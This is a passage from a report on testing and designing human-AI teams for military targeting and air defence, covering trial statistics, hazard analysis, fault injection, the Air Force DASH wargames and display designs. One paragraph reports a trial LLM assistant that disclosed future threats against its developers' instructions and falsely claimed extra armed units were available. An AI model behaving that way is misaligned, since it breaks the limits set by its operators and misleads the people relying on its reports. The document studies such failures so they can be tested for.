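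The trials must also be independent, which is hard to arrange with people. If ten analysts each do 30 trials, each analyst's results will tend to be similar because they depend on the same person's skill, habits and tiredness. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between trials by the same analyst, a standard correction reduces the 300 trials to the equivalent of about 77. A perfect score would then support a failure rate below about 4%, rather than 1%.

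A good team can fail such a test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers who want good teams to pass more often need a longer test that allows a few failures.

Testing alone is an impractical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the usual target for catastrophic failures of fly-by-wire software in civil aircraft is one per billion hours. Demonstrating that the software meets this target with 95% confidence would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation.

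Testers need far fewer trials to discover that a team is unreliable. If reviewers miss half of all errors, testers who plant five will see at least one miss 97% of the time. An armed force that can't run 2,392 trials could still learn a great deal from a few dozen in the worst conditions.

### Updates and new uses

A trial's result applies to the software version that the testers used. Suppose an update reduces the software's errors from 50 to 40 per 1,000 recommendations, but the remaining errors are more convincing, so reviewers miss 70% of them instead of 50%. The number of errors that reviewers miss then rises from 25 to 28, even though the software makes fewer. Replacing one language model with another could have this effect if the new model gives more persuasive reasons for its wrong recommendations.

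Reviewers may also check less carefully as they learn that the software has improved. Strigini and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it applies to missed cancers in breast screening, because mammogram readers see too few of them to notice a change. Analysts who confirm hundreds of labels a day have more chances to notice an improvement.

A change in use can undermine a result even if the software stays the same. If busy periods grow from a quarter of the work to half, and every rate within each type of period stays the same, uncaught errors rise from 25 to about 45 per 1,000 recommendations. Similarly, Patriot's clock fault at Dhahran became dangerous when crews ran the system for days instead of hours.

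If only the mix of cases changes, testers can keep the rates they measured for each type of case and weight them to match the new mix, as Strigini and colleagues do to predict field results from a trial. This works only if the cases of each type remain as difficult as before and reviewers behave in the same way. Reviewers would probably behave differently in a longer war, because those who spend twice as much time in busy periods will also be more tired. After a software update, testers need to measure the software's error rate again and check whether reviewers still catch the errors it now makes.

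## How can tests expose these failures before deployment?

A few dozen trials in the worst conditions can reveal an unreliable team, but testers first have to work out which conditions are worst. It makes sense to start with the cheapest methods. Engineers analyse on paper how an approval could go wrong, then look for faults in the software without operators. Next they put trained crews in a simulator, then test the system in a field exercise. They keep measuring after release because the software and the way people use it will change.

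### Finding the dangerous approvals

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control and doesn't assume that some part has broken. This suits a targeting cell, where a strike can hit a school even when the software runs as designed and the analyst follows the procedure.

Engineers begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as killing civilians or letting an enemy launcher fire. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses, such as a weapon being assigned to a position that its target has left. Next, they draw a diagram of who controls what and how information comes back. In a strike on a launcher, the commander approves the strike and the aircraft carries it out. The commander learns about the target through the sensors, the software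 and the analyst.

The engineers check each command in the diagram against STPA's four standard ways a command can be unsafe. This example applies them to the commander's approval.

| How the approval can be unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | The commander approves a strike on an irrigation rig | The one-page summary leaves out the analyst's doubts |
| Not given when needed | Nobody approves a strike on a real launcher | A call interrupts the commander, who forgets the request |
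| Given too early or too late | The approval comes after the launcher has driven off | The map shows a 20-minute-old position as current |
| Ended too soon or left in force too long | The approval still stands after friendly troops enter the field | The cancellation reaches the analyst but not the aircraft |

The last column lists what to test. For example, the test in the third row is a run in which position updates stop and the testers see whether anyone notices. The same questions could have drawn attention to the order that preceded the 2003 Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, because readying the launchers was safe in one mode but fired a missile in the other.

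STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and engineers can list only the causes they think of.

### Breaking the software on purpose

Testers start with the software's error rate on archived cases, then measure it again with poor data.

In fault injection, testers record a normal run, repeat it with one deliberate fault, and compare the two. The fault might be a missing feed, a late message or a clock that drifts. Testers then increase the fault in steps to find when the output becomes wrong and when the software warns the crew. Suppose a launcher's position is too old to use once updates are a minute late, but the warning appears only after five minutes. The crew would see an outdated position for four minutes without a warning.

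Some failures appear only after a system has been running for a long time. Testers would have found Patriot's clock error by leaving the system on for as long as the crew at Dhahran did. Other failures appear only when faults occur together. Testing ten faults one at a time takes ten runs, and testing every pair takes another 45. Engineers can use the hazard analysis to choose which pairs to test, such as a dropped link during a burst of new tracks.

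Testing a language model requires different faults. Testers could withdraw a set of coordinates halfway through a conversation and check whether the model's draft still contains them. They could also make the model summarise a long history and then ask it about a detail from the beginning.

Red teaming looks for failures that the test planners did not anticipate. A red team acts as an enemy or a careless user and tries to make the whole system, including its operators, fail. It might try to mislead the operators when they are busiest, which a test of the software alone would not cover.

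Ordinary users can also find unexpected failures if testers let them experiment. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial of an assistant, built on OpenAI models from 2024, that suggested how to respond to threats at a guarded site. The researchers invited participants to use it however they wished, which showed that it could reveal threats that had not happened yet, even though the developers had instructed it not to. It also told a participant that more armed units were available when there was only one.

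Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be sound, or the team may have had too little time or skill.

### One experiment in full

Suppose an armed force wants to know how time pressure, interruptions and lost data affect crews who check launcher labels. It recruits 20 two-person crews from units that already use the software. One person checks each label and the other approves it. Each crew works ten two-hour sessions, one per working day for two weeks.

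In eight of these sessions, the crew reviews 60 recommendations, three of them wrong. The eight sessions cover every combination of the conditions below.

| Condition | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | One recommendation every 2 minutes, with 2 minutes to decide | Five in a row with 40 seconds for each, then almost 7 quiet minutes |
| Interruptions | None | 20 radio calls of 15 seconds, each in the middle of a check |
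| Data | All feeds work | New images stop arriving for 40 minutes, without warning |

Both versions of time pressure present 60 recommendations in two hours, so differences in session length or the number of errors can't explain the results.

If the calls came mostly during wrong recommendations, the crew would learn to treat a call as a sign of an error. In each session with calls, one call therefore comes during a wrong recommendation and 19 during correct ones, which keeps the error rate at 5% with or without a call.

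The deadline keeps running during a call, so a crew might miss an error simply because it lost 15 seconds. To check for this, the testers shorten the deadline by 15 seconds, without calling, for another 20 recommendations in the same session, one of which is wrong. The remaining 20 run normally. If crews miss more errors after calls than with shortened deadlines, the interruption did harm beyond the lost time.

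In the other two sessions, the crew works without the software's labels and decides what similar images show, once with the easy version of every condition and once with the hard version. To test the AI alone, the testers run the software on the same cases, cut the same feeds, and treat every recommendation as accepted.

The wrong recommendations should be real mistakes that the software made on archived cases. Testers choose three for each session, which fixes the error rate in the session at 5%, so they have to measure the software's true error rate on the whole archive. The software will probably make different mistakes when the image feed is cut, so testers need to collect those separately.

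The crews take the ten sessions in ten different orders, with two crews following each order, so that every type of session comes early for some crews and late for others. If all the crews worked without the software first, any improvement with it could come from practice. The testers also rotate the images so that no condition gets the easiest ones.

The testers record five outcomes.

| Outcome | Measurement |
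|---|---|
| Errors caught | Share of wrong recommendations that the crew rejects in time |
| Good advice rejected | Share of correct recommendations that the crew rejects |
| Resumption lag | Time from the end of a call to the first action on the suspended check |
| Time to notice a fault | Time from the loss of the image feed to the crew's first report of it |
| Recovery | Time from the feed's return until the crew has rechecked the labels it approved on old images |

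Testers need to decide in advance how to count a recommendation that expires before the crew responds. In a targeting cell, a strike does not go ahead without a response, whereas Patriot in automatic mode can launch without one.

The eight sessions with the software produce 9,600 recommendations, 480 of them wrong. To judge the effect of time pressure, the testers compare how often crews catch the 240 errors in the easy version and the 240 in the hard one. If crews catch about half of the errors and their misses are independent, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13 percentage points. Comparing interruptions with shortened deadlines leaves only 80 errors in each group, so the difference would have to be about 22 points for the same chance of detection. The experiment can therefore identify the most harmful conditions, but it is far too small to show that crews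 miss fewer than 1% of errors in each one.

The comparison with the AI alone matters because adding a person doesn't always help. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work with simulated robot swarms that searched for resources. The swarms did best without an operator in simple surroundings, but in complex ones they did best when an operator could direct selected groups. Similarly, a targeting crew might improve the software's results in quiet sessions but worsen them in busy ones, which an average over all sessions would hide.

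### Measuring awareness and workload

The five outcomes show whether a crew missed an error, but not whether the crew had lost track of the situation or was too busy. Testers can find this out in several ways, each with a weakness.

A freeze probe stops the simulation without warning and blanks the screens. The operators then answer questions such as where a track was, whether it was friendly and where it was heading. The testers compare the answers with the simulator's records. Unlike the self-ratings in the experiment on air traffic control graduates, the probe measures what people know.

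In a live query, a tester asks the operator a question while the simulation keeps running and the display stays visible. The tester might ask over the radio, for instance, which of two aircraft will reach the ship first. Because the operator can look for the answer, testers measure how long it takes, and an operator who understands the situation should answer quickly. Some testers first ask whether the operator is ready for a question and treat the delay before the operator agrees as a sign of workload.

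Both methods interrupt the operator. In the UNRAVEL experiment, interruptions of under three seconds doubled the rate of errors on the next step, and a freeze lasts far longer. Operators also learn from the questions what the testers think is important. An operator who has just had to recall a track's altitude will probably watch altitudes more closely afterward.

Endsley, who developed the freeze method, stopped air-combat simulations for up to two minutes and found no measurable effect on pilots' performance. This suggests that freezes don't change the overall result of a simulated fight, but that measure could miss a skipped step in a single check. A freeze is also less disruptive than a real interruption because the aircraft stop moving during it.

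In the experiment above, the testers could avoid the problem by asking their questions only at the end. After the sixtieth recommendation, the session would continue for a few unscored minutes and then freeze at an unpredictable moment. This yields only one measurement per session, but the questions can't disturb the results.

For workload, the usual tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that operators fill in after a run. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. They also compare the six in pairs and say which contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the overall score is

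workload = (sum of each rating × the number of times the operator chose it) / 15

In an invented example, an analyst gives these ratings:

| Scale | Rating | Times chosen | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |

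The products add up to 1,110, which gives a workload score of 74. The questionnaire doesn't interrupt the task, but it relies on memory and reduces two hours to one number. A session with a terrible ten minutes can get the same score as one that was moderately hard throughout.

A secondary task measures workload as it changes. The operator presses a button whenever a small light comes on, and slower presses suggest that the main task is taking up more of the operator's capacity. Because the light is also a distraction, testers should include some runs without it to see how much it affects the main task.

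Eye tracking records where people look without asking anything of them. It can show that an analyst never looked at the image, which helps distinguish complacency from automation bias. But it can't show whether an analyst who did look understood the image.

The British trial shows why combining these measures helps. Price and colleagues tested ten employees of CAE, a simulation company, none of whom had military experience. Each person protected the site in four short runs, with few or many threats and with or without the AI assistant. The order varied between participants.

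When there were 14 threats, participants investigated 83.6% of them without the assistant but only 67.1% with it, a difference of about two threats per run. They may have missed more because reading the assistant's advice took time away from watching the site. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the map for 74 seconds less when the assistant was running. They also rated their workload slightly higher with the assistant (70.7 against 65.9), but its effect on overall workload wasn't statistically significant.

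Participants fully resolved 42.1% of threats without the assistant and 41.4% with it. A tester who recorded only resolved threats and workload ratings would probably have concluded that the assistant did no harm.

Ten novices can't represent a military crew, and the assistant's long text answers were slow to read. Several of the printed test statistics don't match their significance levels, although the direct comparison of threats investigated with and without the assistant is clear. The trial had no planted errors or interruptions, and no run in which the AI worked alone.

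### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tried AI planning tools with serving operators in a series of two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The operators are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre.

According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, and each DASH event concentrates on one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that battle managers first run a scenario with their normal tools while software teams watch. The teams then write AI tools for the decision and try them in similar scenarios, with feedback from the battle managers.

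| Event | Decision | Speed, as officials or operators reported it | Quality, as officials reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What actions are possible against an object | Team's decision time cut to about a seventh | Machine errors "on par" with human error |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use | Seconds, against 10 to 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par" with humans, but some plans not viable |
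| DASH 3, September 2025 | How to carry out a whole operation | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Possible actions and whole plans | No figures | No figures |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports a sevenfold gain in speed at the first event. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. But the battle managers always worked without the tools first, and the later scenarios were similar, so practice could account for some of the improvement, though probably not for such a large gain in speed.

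The May 2026 event, MASH, linked tools from different companies so that one tool's output became the next one's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a battle manager who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six. He was comparing two weeks, so here too practice could explain the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the analysis was still under way.

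When tools are linked, testers need to measure the error rate of the whole system. If three tools were each right 90% of the time, their mistakes were independent, and any mistake spoiled the plan, only about 73% of plans would be sound. A later tool might also catch an earlier mistake, which only a test of the whole sequence would reveal.

### How usable were the plans?

Officials gave different accounts of how well the AI performed in DASH 2. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. A few days later, The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quoted Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the event, as saying that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the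 example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud.

Both accounts can be true, because people also make plans that don't work. But a commander can take little reassurance from "on par" without knowing the human error rate, which the official account leaves out.

The figures for speed and quantity also differ. Claude recalled that the software took about 8 seconds and people took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times as fast. Claude compared ten plans from the software with three from people, while the official figure was 30 times as many options. They may have been counting different things, such as the software's raw output and the plans that a crew finished.

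Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew that spent 10 seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to look at them all. The tools ranked their solutions, so a crew would presumably read only the first few. A test should measure how often those are wrong. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

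*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans in DASH 3 were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Plans without hallucinations could still contain the type of mistake Claude described, in which every stated fact is true but the plan ignores the weather.

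Ohlund gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave operators unfamiliar problems, including some outside air operations, and put them under heavy time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for what operators normally use. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had converted all of the briefing's spreadsheets and text into a form the software could read.

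The 97% is therefore the best of several tools' results on carefully prepared data, while the 48% comes from people working outside their usual field. The published accounts don't give the other tools' scores or how many plans the evaluators judged. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

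The comparison also omits crews working with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it. It compares the software's plans with people's plans, so it doesn't show how often a crew using the software approved a bad plan or rejected a good one. In DASH 2, some tools explained their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. The chatbot experiments suggest that testers should check whether these explanations raise confidence only when the ranking is right.

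DASH's organisers don't present it as a reliability test. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz told DefenseScoop that people go into a test expecting to pass, whereas his unit goes in expecting to discover something new. The results help the Air Force decide what software to ask for, but citing the 97% as evidence that a crew can rely on a tool in war would be misleading.

### Did DASH include interruptions or bad data?

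None of the public accounts describes a run in which the organisers deliberately interrupted operators during a check, cut a data link or planted a wrong recommendation. Ohlund said that DASH 2 kept operators "saturated with a realistic workload", and new taskings sometimes arrived several at a time. This workload probably caused some unplanned interruptions, but the accounts don't report how long operators took to resume their tasks or what they missed.

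Data problems did occur, apparently by accident. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit hosting the events, told DefenseScoop that some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force hadn't supplied weather data. In DASH 2, tools also failed to recognise a particular message. The organisers didn't publish how many of the resulting bad recommendations the crews caught.

DASH 3 came closer to including a planned disturbance. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects manually, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Finney called weather a key focus of the event, while Ohlund told Henley that it wasn't a primary one. If the crew was told of a closure that wasn't entered into the software, the run would have tested whether they noticed a plan that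 used the closed airfield. It is unclear from the accounts whether this happened.

The next DASH took place in July 2026, according to the date on a photograph in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The article reports that the rules of engagement changed while scenarios were running, which is a good test of whether software or operators keep working from outdated instructions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* adds that researchers collected workload data. Their lead scientist said the event demonstrated that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources, but neither article gives measurements.

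The Air Force could fill much of this gap cheaply, since it already has the simulator, trained operators and researchers who measure workload. It would need to add planned calls, a feed that stops and a few deliberately wrong recommendations.

### Would a crew under test stay alert?

Crews who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift, so a test could make the team look safer than it is. This is a serious objection to short demonstrations, particularly when the developers sit behind the operators, as they did at MASH.

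Knowing that participants were being watched is less reason to doubt a bad result than a good one. Skitka's students and the nuclear crews at Halden knew that researchers were watching, yet both groups often made mistakes when their aid or instruments were wrong. If people miss errors while they are trying to impress a tester, they will probably miss them at work too. However, an unfamiliar tool or an unusual scenario can make people perform worse in a test than they would after months of practice.

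Long test sessions can expose declines in attention that short ones would not show. Mackworth's servicemen began to miss more signals after half an hour, so ten-minute runs like those in the British trial are too short to reveal this decline. The 45-minute DASH 2 runs could have caught only its beginning. They also kept the operators busy, whereas a vigilance decrement is most likely on a quiet watch. People can try hard for an hour because someone is watching, but few can keep that up for several night shifts in a row.

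Testers can also make the system's errors rare and not announce them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test with frequent errors could therefore overstate how well a crew would catch rare ones, but collecting the same number of errors takes five times as long if 1% of recommendations are wrong instead of 5%.

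Testers can tell crews that wrong recommendations will appear at some point in the next three months, without saying when or how many. This is fairer than telling them nothing, which would deceive them, and crews would soon hear about the tests from each other anyway. They may be alert for the first few days, but they will find it hard to stay suspicious for three months.

Embedded trials put test cases into ordinary work. Airport security services already do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns that it was a test after responding. Screeners know that any X-ray might include a fake weapon, which probably makes them more careful. If the tests never stop, however, that extra care becomes part of the normal job, so the measured catch rate applies to normal work.

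Copying this in a live targeting system would be dangerous because a false launcher on a commander's map could get someone killed, whereas a false weapon on an airport screen delays a suitcase. A planted error could also spread, as the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship did. An armed force would need a technical barrier that removes the test case before it leaves the first reviewer's screen, and proof that the barrier works when the network fails. Even then, each test case would take time away from a real target. Most units would be safer planting errors during exercises on a separate network.

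### From exercises to daily use

A field exercise can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as unreliable radios, other units' habits and equipment that has been running for days. DASH used unclassified substitutes for real networks, so a tool that did well there could still fail on late or incomplete data from an actual radar. In an exercise without live weapons, testers can switch off a link during a watch change and see whether the new crew learns about it. Such an exercise might have shown Gettysburg's crew how badly they coped without reliable IFF, but the Navy had cut theirs to two days.

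After release, the system can log when each recommendation arrives, whether the reviewer opens the image, how long the check takes and what the reviewer decides. If reviewers suddenly spend half as long on each check, supervisors should find out why. The reviewers may have become more skilled or stopped looking, and the log can't show which because it doesn't contain the correct answers.

A second team can supply some of those answers by re-examining a random sample of approved recommendations, using fresh sources and without seeing the first decision. The team plants no errors, so nothing false can leak into operations, but the method is slow. If 2.5% of approvals are wrong, a team that re-examines 50 a week will find about one bad approval a week on average, and only if its sources are good enough to reveal the mistake. Detecting a doubling of the error rate could take months, and by then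 the developers may have replaced the model.

For that reason, an armed force shouldn't wait for the sample to show a problem before it tests again. A new model, a new data source or a much faster pace of operations should each trigger another round with planted errors. The crews need not repeat all ten sessions. They could start with the combination of conditions that caused the most missed errors last time, then test any new hazards the change introduced.

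## Which designs and working practices reduce these failures?

If tests show that analysts miss errors after phone calls, an armed force can change the display, the schedule, the training or the software. Researchers have tried many such changes, mostly with students in simulators. Several helped with one problem and made another worse, so designers need to test each change on the whole job.

### Showing people what they missed

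A recovery display lists what changed during an interruption, which should save the returning operator from searching for the changes. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) describes one built at MIT for a commander who supervises drones protecting a convoy. Icons on a timeline marked attacks on the convoy, lost drones, broken communication links and strikes scheduled too late to protect the convoy. For most of these events, selecting the icon showed more detail on the main map.

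*Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) reports the same trial. Twelve students and recent graduates, six of them in officer training, ran the mission with or without the timeline. They left the room for a minute at a time to do puzzles. Among those in officer training, participants with the timeline took 25 seconds longer to act on their return than those without it. Among the others, the difference was about one second. Participants with the timeline tended to make better decisions in complex situations. Neither overall effect was statistically significant, and only two people ever clicked on the timeline. It was on a separate tablet, and participants found it distracting to look back and forth.

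*Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)* (Sasangohar, 2009) tested the timeline again with 24 people and got the opposite result for speed. Participants recovered in an average of 9.8 seconds with the timeline and 28.0 without it, and they made more accurate decisions in both simple and complex situations. This time the missions were harder, the interruptions lasted two minutes instead of one, and participants had to pass a test before starting. Any of these changes could explain the reversal. Longer absences make memory less useful, and better-trained people may know when to look at the timeline.

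He then moved the timeline onto the main map and tested it with 14 participants. Most preferred it there, but the move made no overall difference to recovery time. It seemed to speed up complex decisions and slow down simple ones, perhaps because people kept gathering information after the answer was obvious.

Support tools did more harm in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015). Sixty-two students defended a simulated warship by classifying aircraft and firing at hostile ones. One group had a timeline of when each aircraft would reach the ship, another had a table that logged every change, and a third had neither. In half the runs, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while students answered questions.

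Students without a tool took 2.1 seconds to resume the task, compared with 3.0 seconds for the timeline group and 2.6 for the table group. The table group also reported a higher mental load. The timeline group took longer to destroy hostile aircraft, even in uninterrupted runs, so the timeline seems to have made the whole task harder.

Students who had a tool spent only about 4% to 6% of their viewing time on it in the first three seconds after an interruption. They looked mostly at the centre of the radar, whereas students without a tool looked mostly at its edge. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that a heavier workload had narrowed the tool users' attention. A tool can take up attention that operators need to rebuild their picture of the situation, even if they seldom consult the tool.

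The tools had little chance to help in this experiment, however, because no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption. Sasangohar's participants returned to situations that required a decision. A recovery display is therefore most promising for trained operators who are away long enough to miss something important. A Patriot crew with seconds to veto a launch probably doesn't have time to read one.

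### Holding messages back

Another approach is to delay interruptions until the person can deal with them. *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes a wearable system for foot soldiers that estimated workload from brain and heart signals. When workload was high, the system diverted low-priority radio messages to a handheld computer as text. Urgent messages still came by radio, with a louder tone.

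This system is an example of adaptive automation, which changes how much it does as the operator's condition or workload changes. It switched off only after workload had fallen and the operator had read the delayed messages, because a new radio message might make no sense without the earlier ones.

Eight male civilians tested a system that diverted some of their messages. They walked outdoors while counting reported soldiers and civilians, directing squads and answering arithmetic problems. When messages came quickly, they counted and directed squads more accurately with the system than without it. But they ignored the diverted messages. Their average score on questions about the wider situation fell from 30% to zero, although only five people's data were usable.

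The benefit depends on who decides what is urgent. The experimenters assigned every message a priority in advance, but in a real targeting cell, software might rank a report about friendly troops as routine before anyone realises those troops are near a target.

The workload estimate can also be wrong. Dorneich's group had classified the workload of people on the move with 70% to 95% accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded, and the operator is overloaded for 10 minutes in every 100. It will correctly flag 8 of those minutes and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, so it will hold messages back unnecessarily in more than two-thirds of the minutes it flags.

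Adaptive automation can also give people more to do. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers take over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, they were better at catching the automation's failures. A targeting cell could similarly ask analysts to classify some images unaided during quiet periods. That would take time from other reviews, and handing work back to analysts in the middle of an attack would be dangerous.

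### Directing the eyes

Eye tracking lets software point out only what an operator seems to have missed. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this in a later version of the convoy mission. If participants didn't look at an important change within three seconds, a message or a flashing box appeared on the map. The 25 participants were students with military training, and each completed one run with the cues and one without.

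Overall, participants scored higher with the cues on a measure that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. The improvement appeared only among participants whose first run had no cues. Practice could explain this pattern if it helped about as much as the cues did, because the two benefits would add up when the cues came second and cancel out when they came first. A trial with separate groups for the cued and uncued runs could check this.

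The cues had no significant effect on how soon participants made their first decision after an interruption. The median time fell from 11 to 7 seconds for complex decisions and rose from 4 to 5 for simple ones. The trial may have been too small to detect a real gain on the complex decisions.

*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, June 2026) reports a trial that added a beep and a spoken message to visual cues. Thirty-five participants did one run with visual cues alone and another with sound as well. With sound, they noticed 64.3% of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8% without it. The sound can't have pointed them to those events, since it hadn't played yet. It may have made them more alert in general, but the researchers didn't measure alertness.

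Participants also scored about 9 points higher out of 100 with sound. The difference was barely statistically significant, in a model the researchers chose from many possible combinations of factors. Every run included cues, so the trial can't show how much either version helped.

Faster detection did not seem to lead to faster decisions. The system gave a cue when participants either missed an event or noticed it but did nothing. It gave cues about equally often with and without sound, although participants noticed more events with sound. Although they did not time decisions directly, Jei and colleagues infer that sound made participants no quicker to act on what they saw. This result fits the January trial.

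One suggestion is that future versions of the tool should also recommend an action. That might speed up decisions, but the tool would then give advice as well as direct attention, which brings the risks of automation bias. An easier first step would be to find out why people hesitated. Some may have been checking whether action was necessary, as reviewers should.

The researchers also found that participants who kept to one scanning routine for longer scored lower, and they recommend training commanders to scan more flexibly. But poor performance could have caused the longer routines. In the January trial, participants looked longer at the convoy's health when they had no cues, probably because the convoy was in more trouble.

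### Showing age and doubt

A display could show how old each target's position is. For targets that someone is about to approve, it could also draw a circle around everywhere the target could have gone since. If every parked launcher had a circle, the circles would soon cover the map and analysts might switch them off.

The age shown on a label has to be the age of the evidence. At Minab, a label showing the date of the last review would have made the database entry look more recent than the evidence behind it.

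Displaying the software's confidence can also help. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a simulated aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Pilots who saw its confidence change from moment to moment were better at recognising when to reject its advice and had fewer stalls. This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. A prominent confidence display would have made the Air Force's experimental targeting program even more misleading, because the program was overconfident.

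### Judging before seeing the answer

An analyst who has already seen the word "launcher" may find it hard to see an irrigation rig, so a cell can require the analyst to record a judgement before seeing the software's label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in 2021 with people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were just shown the advice and an explanation. They also liked these designs less, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

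Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to change it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants identified each aircraft before they saw any advice, and they seldom switched even though their initial answers were barely better than chance. Requiring an independent judgement first is therefore more useful for experts who can judge the image well than for beginners who need the advice.

If the extra step adds 30 seconds to a two-minute review, an analyst can complete 24 reviews an hour instead of 30. With 20 recommendations arriving each hour, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to more than 12 in the queueing model used earlier. The analyst's judgement also isn't fully independent if the software chose which object to put a box around, or if the analyst and the software rely on the same database.

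A second reviewer should likewise work from a different source and without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Reviewing everything twice doubles the labour, but a cell could reserve the second review for doubtful cases. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 80,000 women, published in 2023, software decided whether each X-ray needed one reader or two. This cut readings by 44%, and readers found at least as many cancers. Hospitals can check such a system because they eventually learn who had cancer. Armed forces often never learn the truth about a target, so they would find it harder to notice if the software was sending dangerous cases to a single reviewer.

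### Pace, watches and handovers

A cell can also limit how many recommendations each analyst receives. If 27 arrive every hour but the analyst receives only 20, the average wait for those 20 stays near 4 minutes. The other 7 still need a decision, and by the end of an eight-hour shift 56 have gone unreviewed. A second analyst could share the work, reducing the wait to under two minutes and leaving none unreviewed. A limit therefore protects the quality of checking, but it means accepting missed targets or paying for more staff. Air defence crews can't limit their workload this way because they don't control how fast missiles arrive.

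Rotating people helps on long watches. Mackworth found that servicemen who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. For sleep, the timing of whole shifts matters more. Naval Postgraduate School researchers found that sailors aboard the destroyer USS Jason Dunham who worked three hours and then had nine off did better on vigilance tests than those who alternated six hours on and six off.

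The better schedule needs four people for each post instead of two, and it doubles the number of handovers from four to eight a day. On Gettysburg, knowledge of the failing identification equipment was lost around a watch change. A 2014 study in nine children's hospitals found 23% fewer medical errors after staff adopted a standard handover format and trained in using it, and handovers took no longer. A similar format for a ship could include equipment faults, friendly aircraft still in the air and any label the previous watch doubted, but it would work only if that watch had recognised the problem.

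### Training after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which produced a new display and new training.

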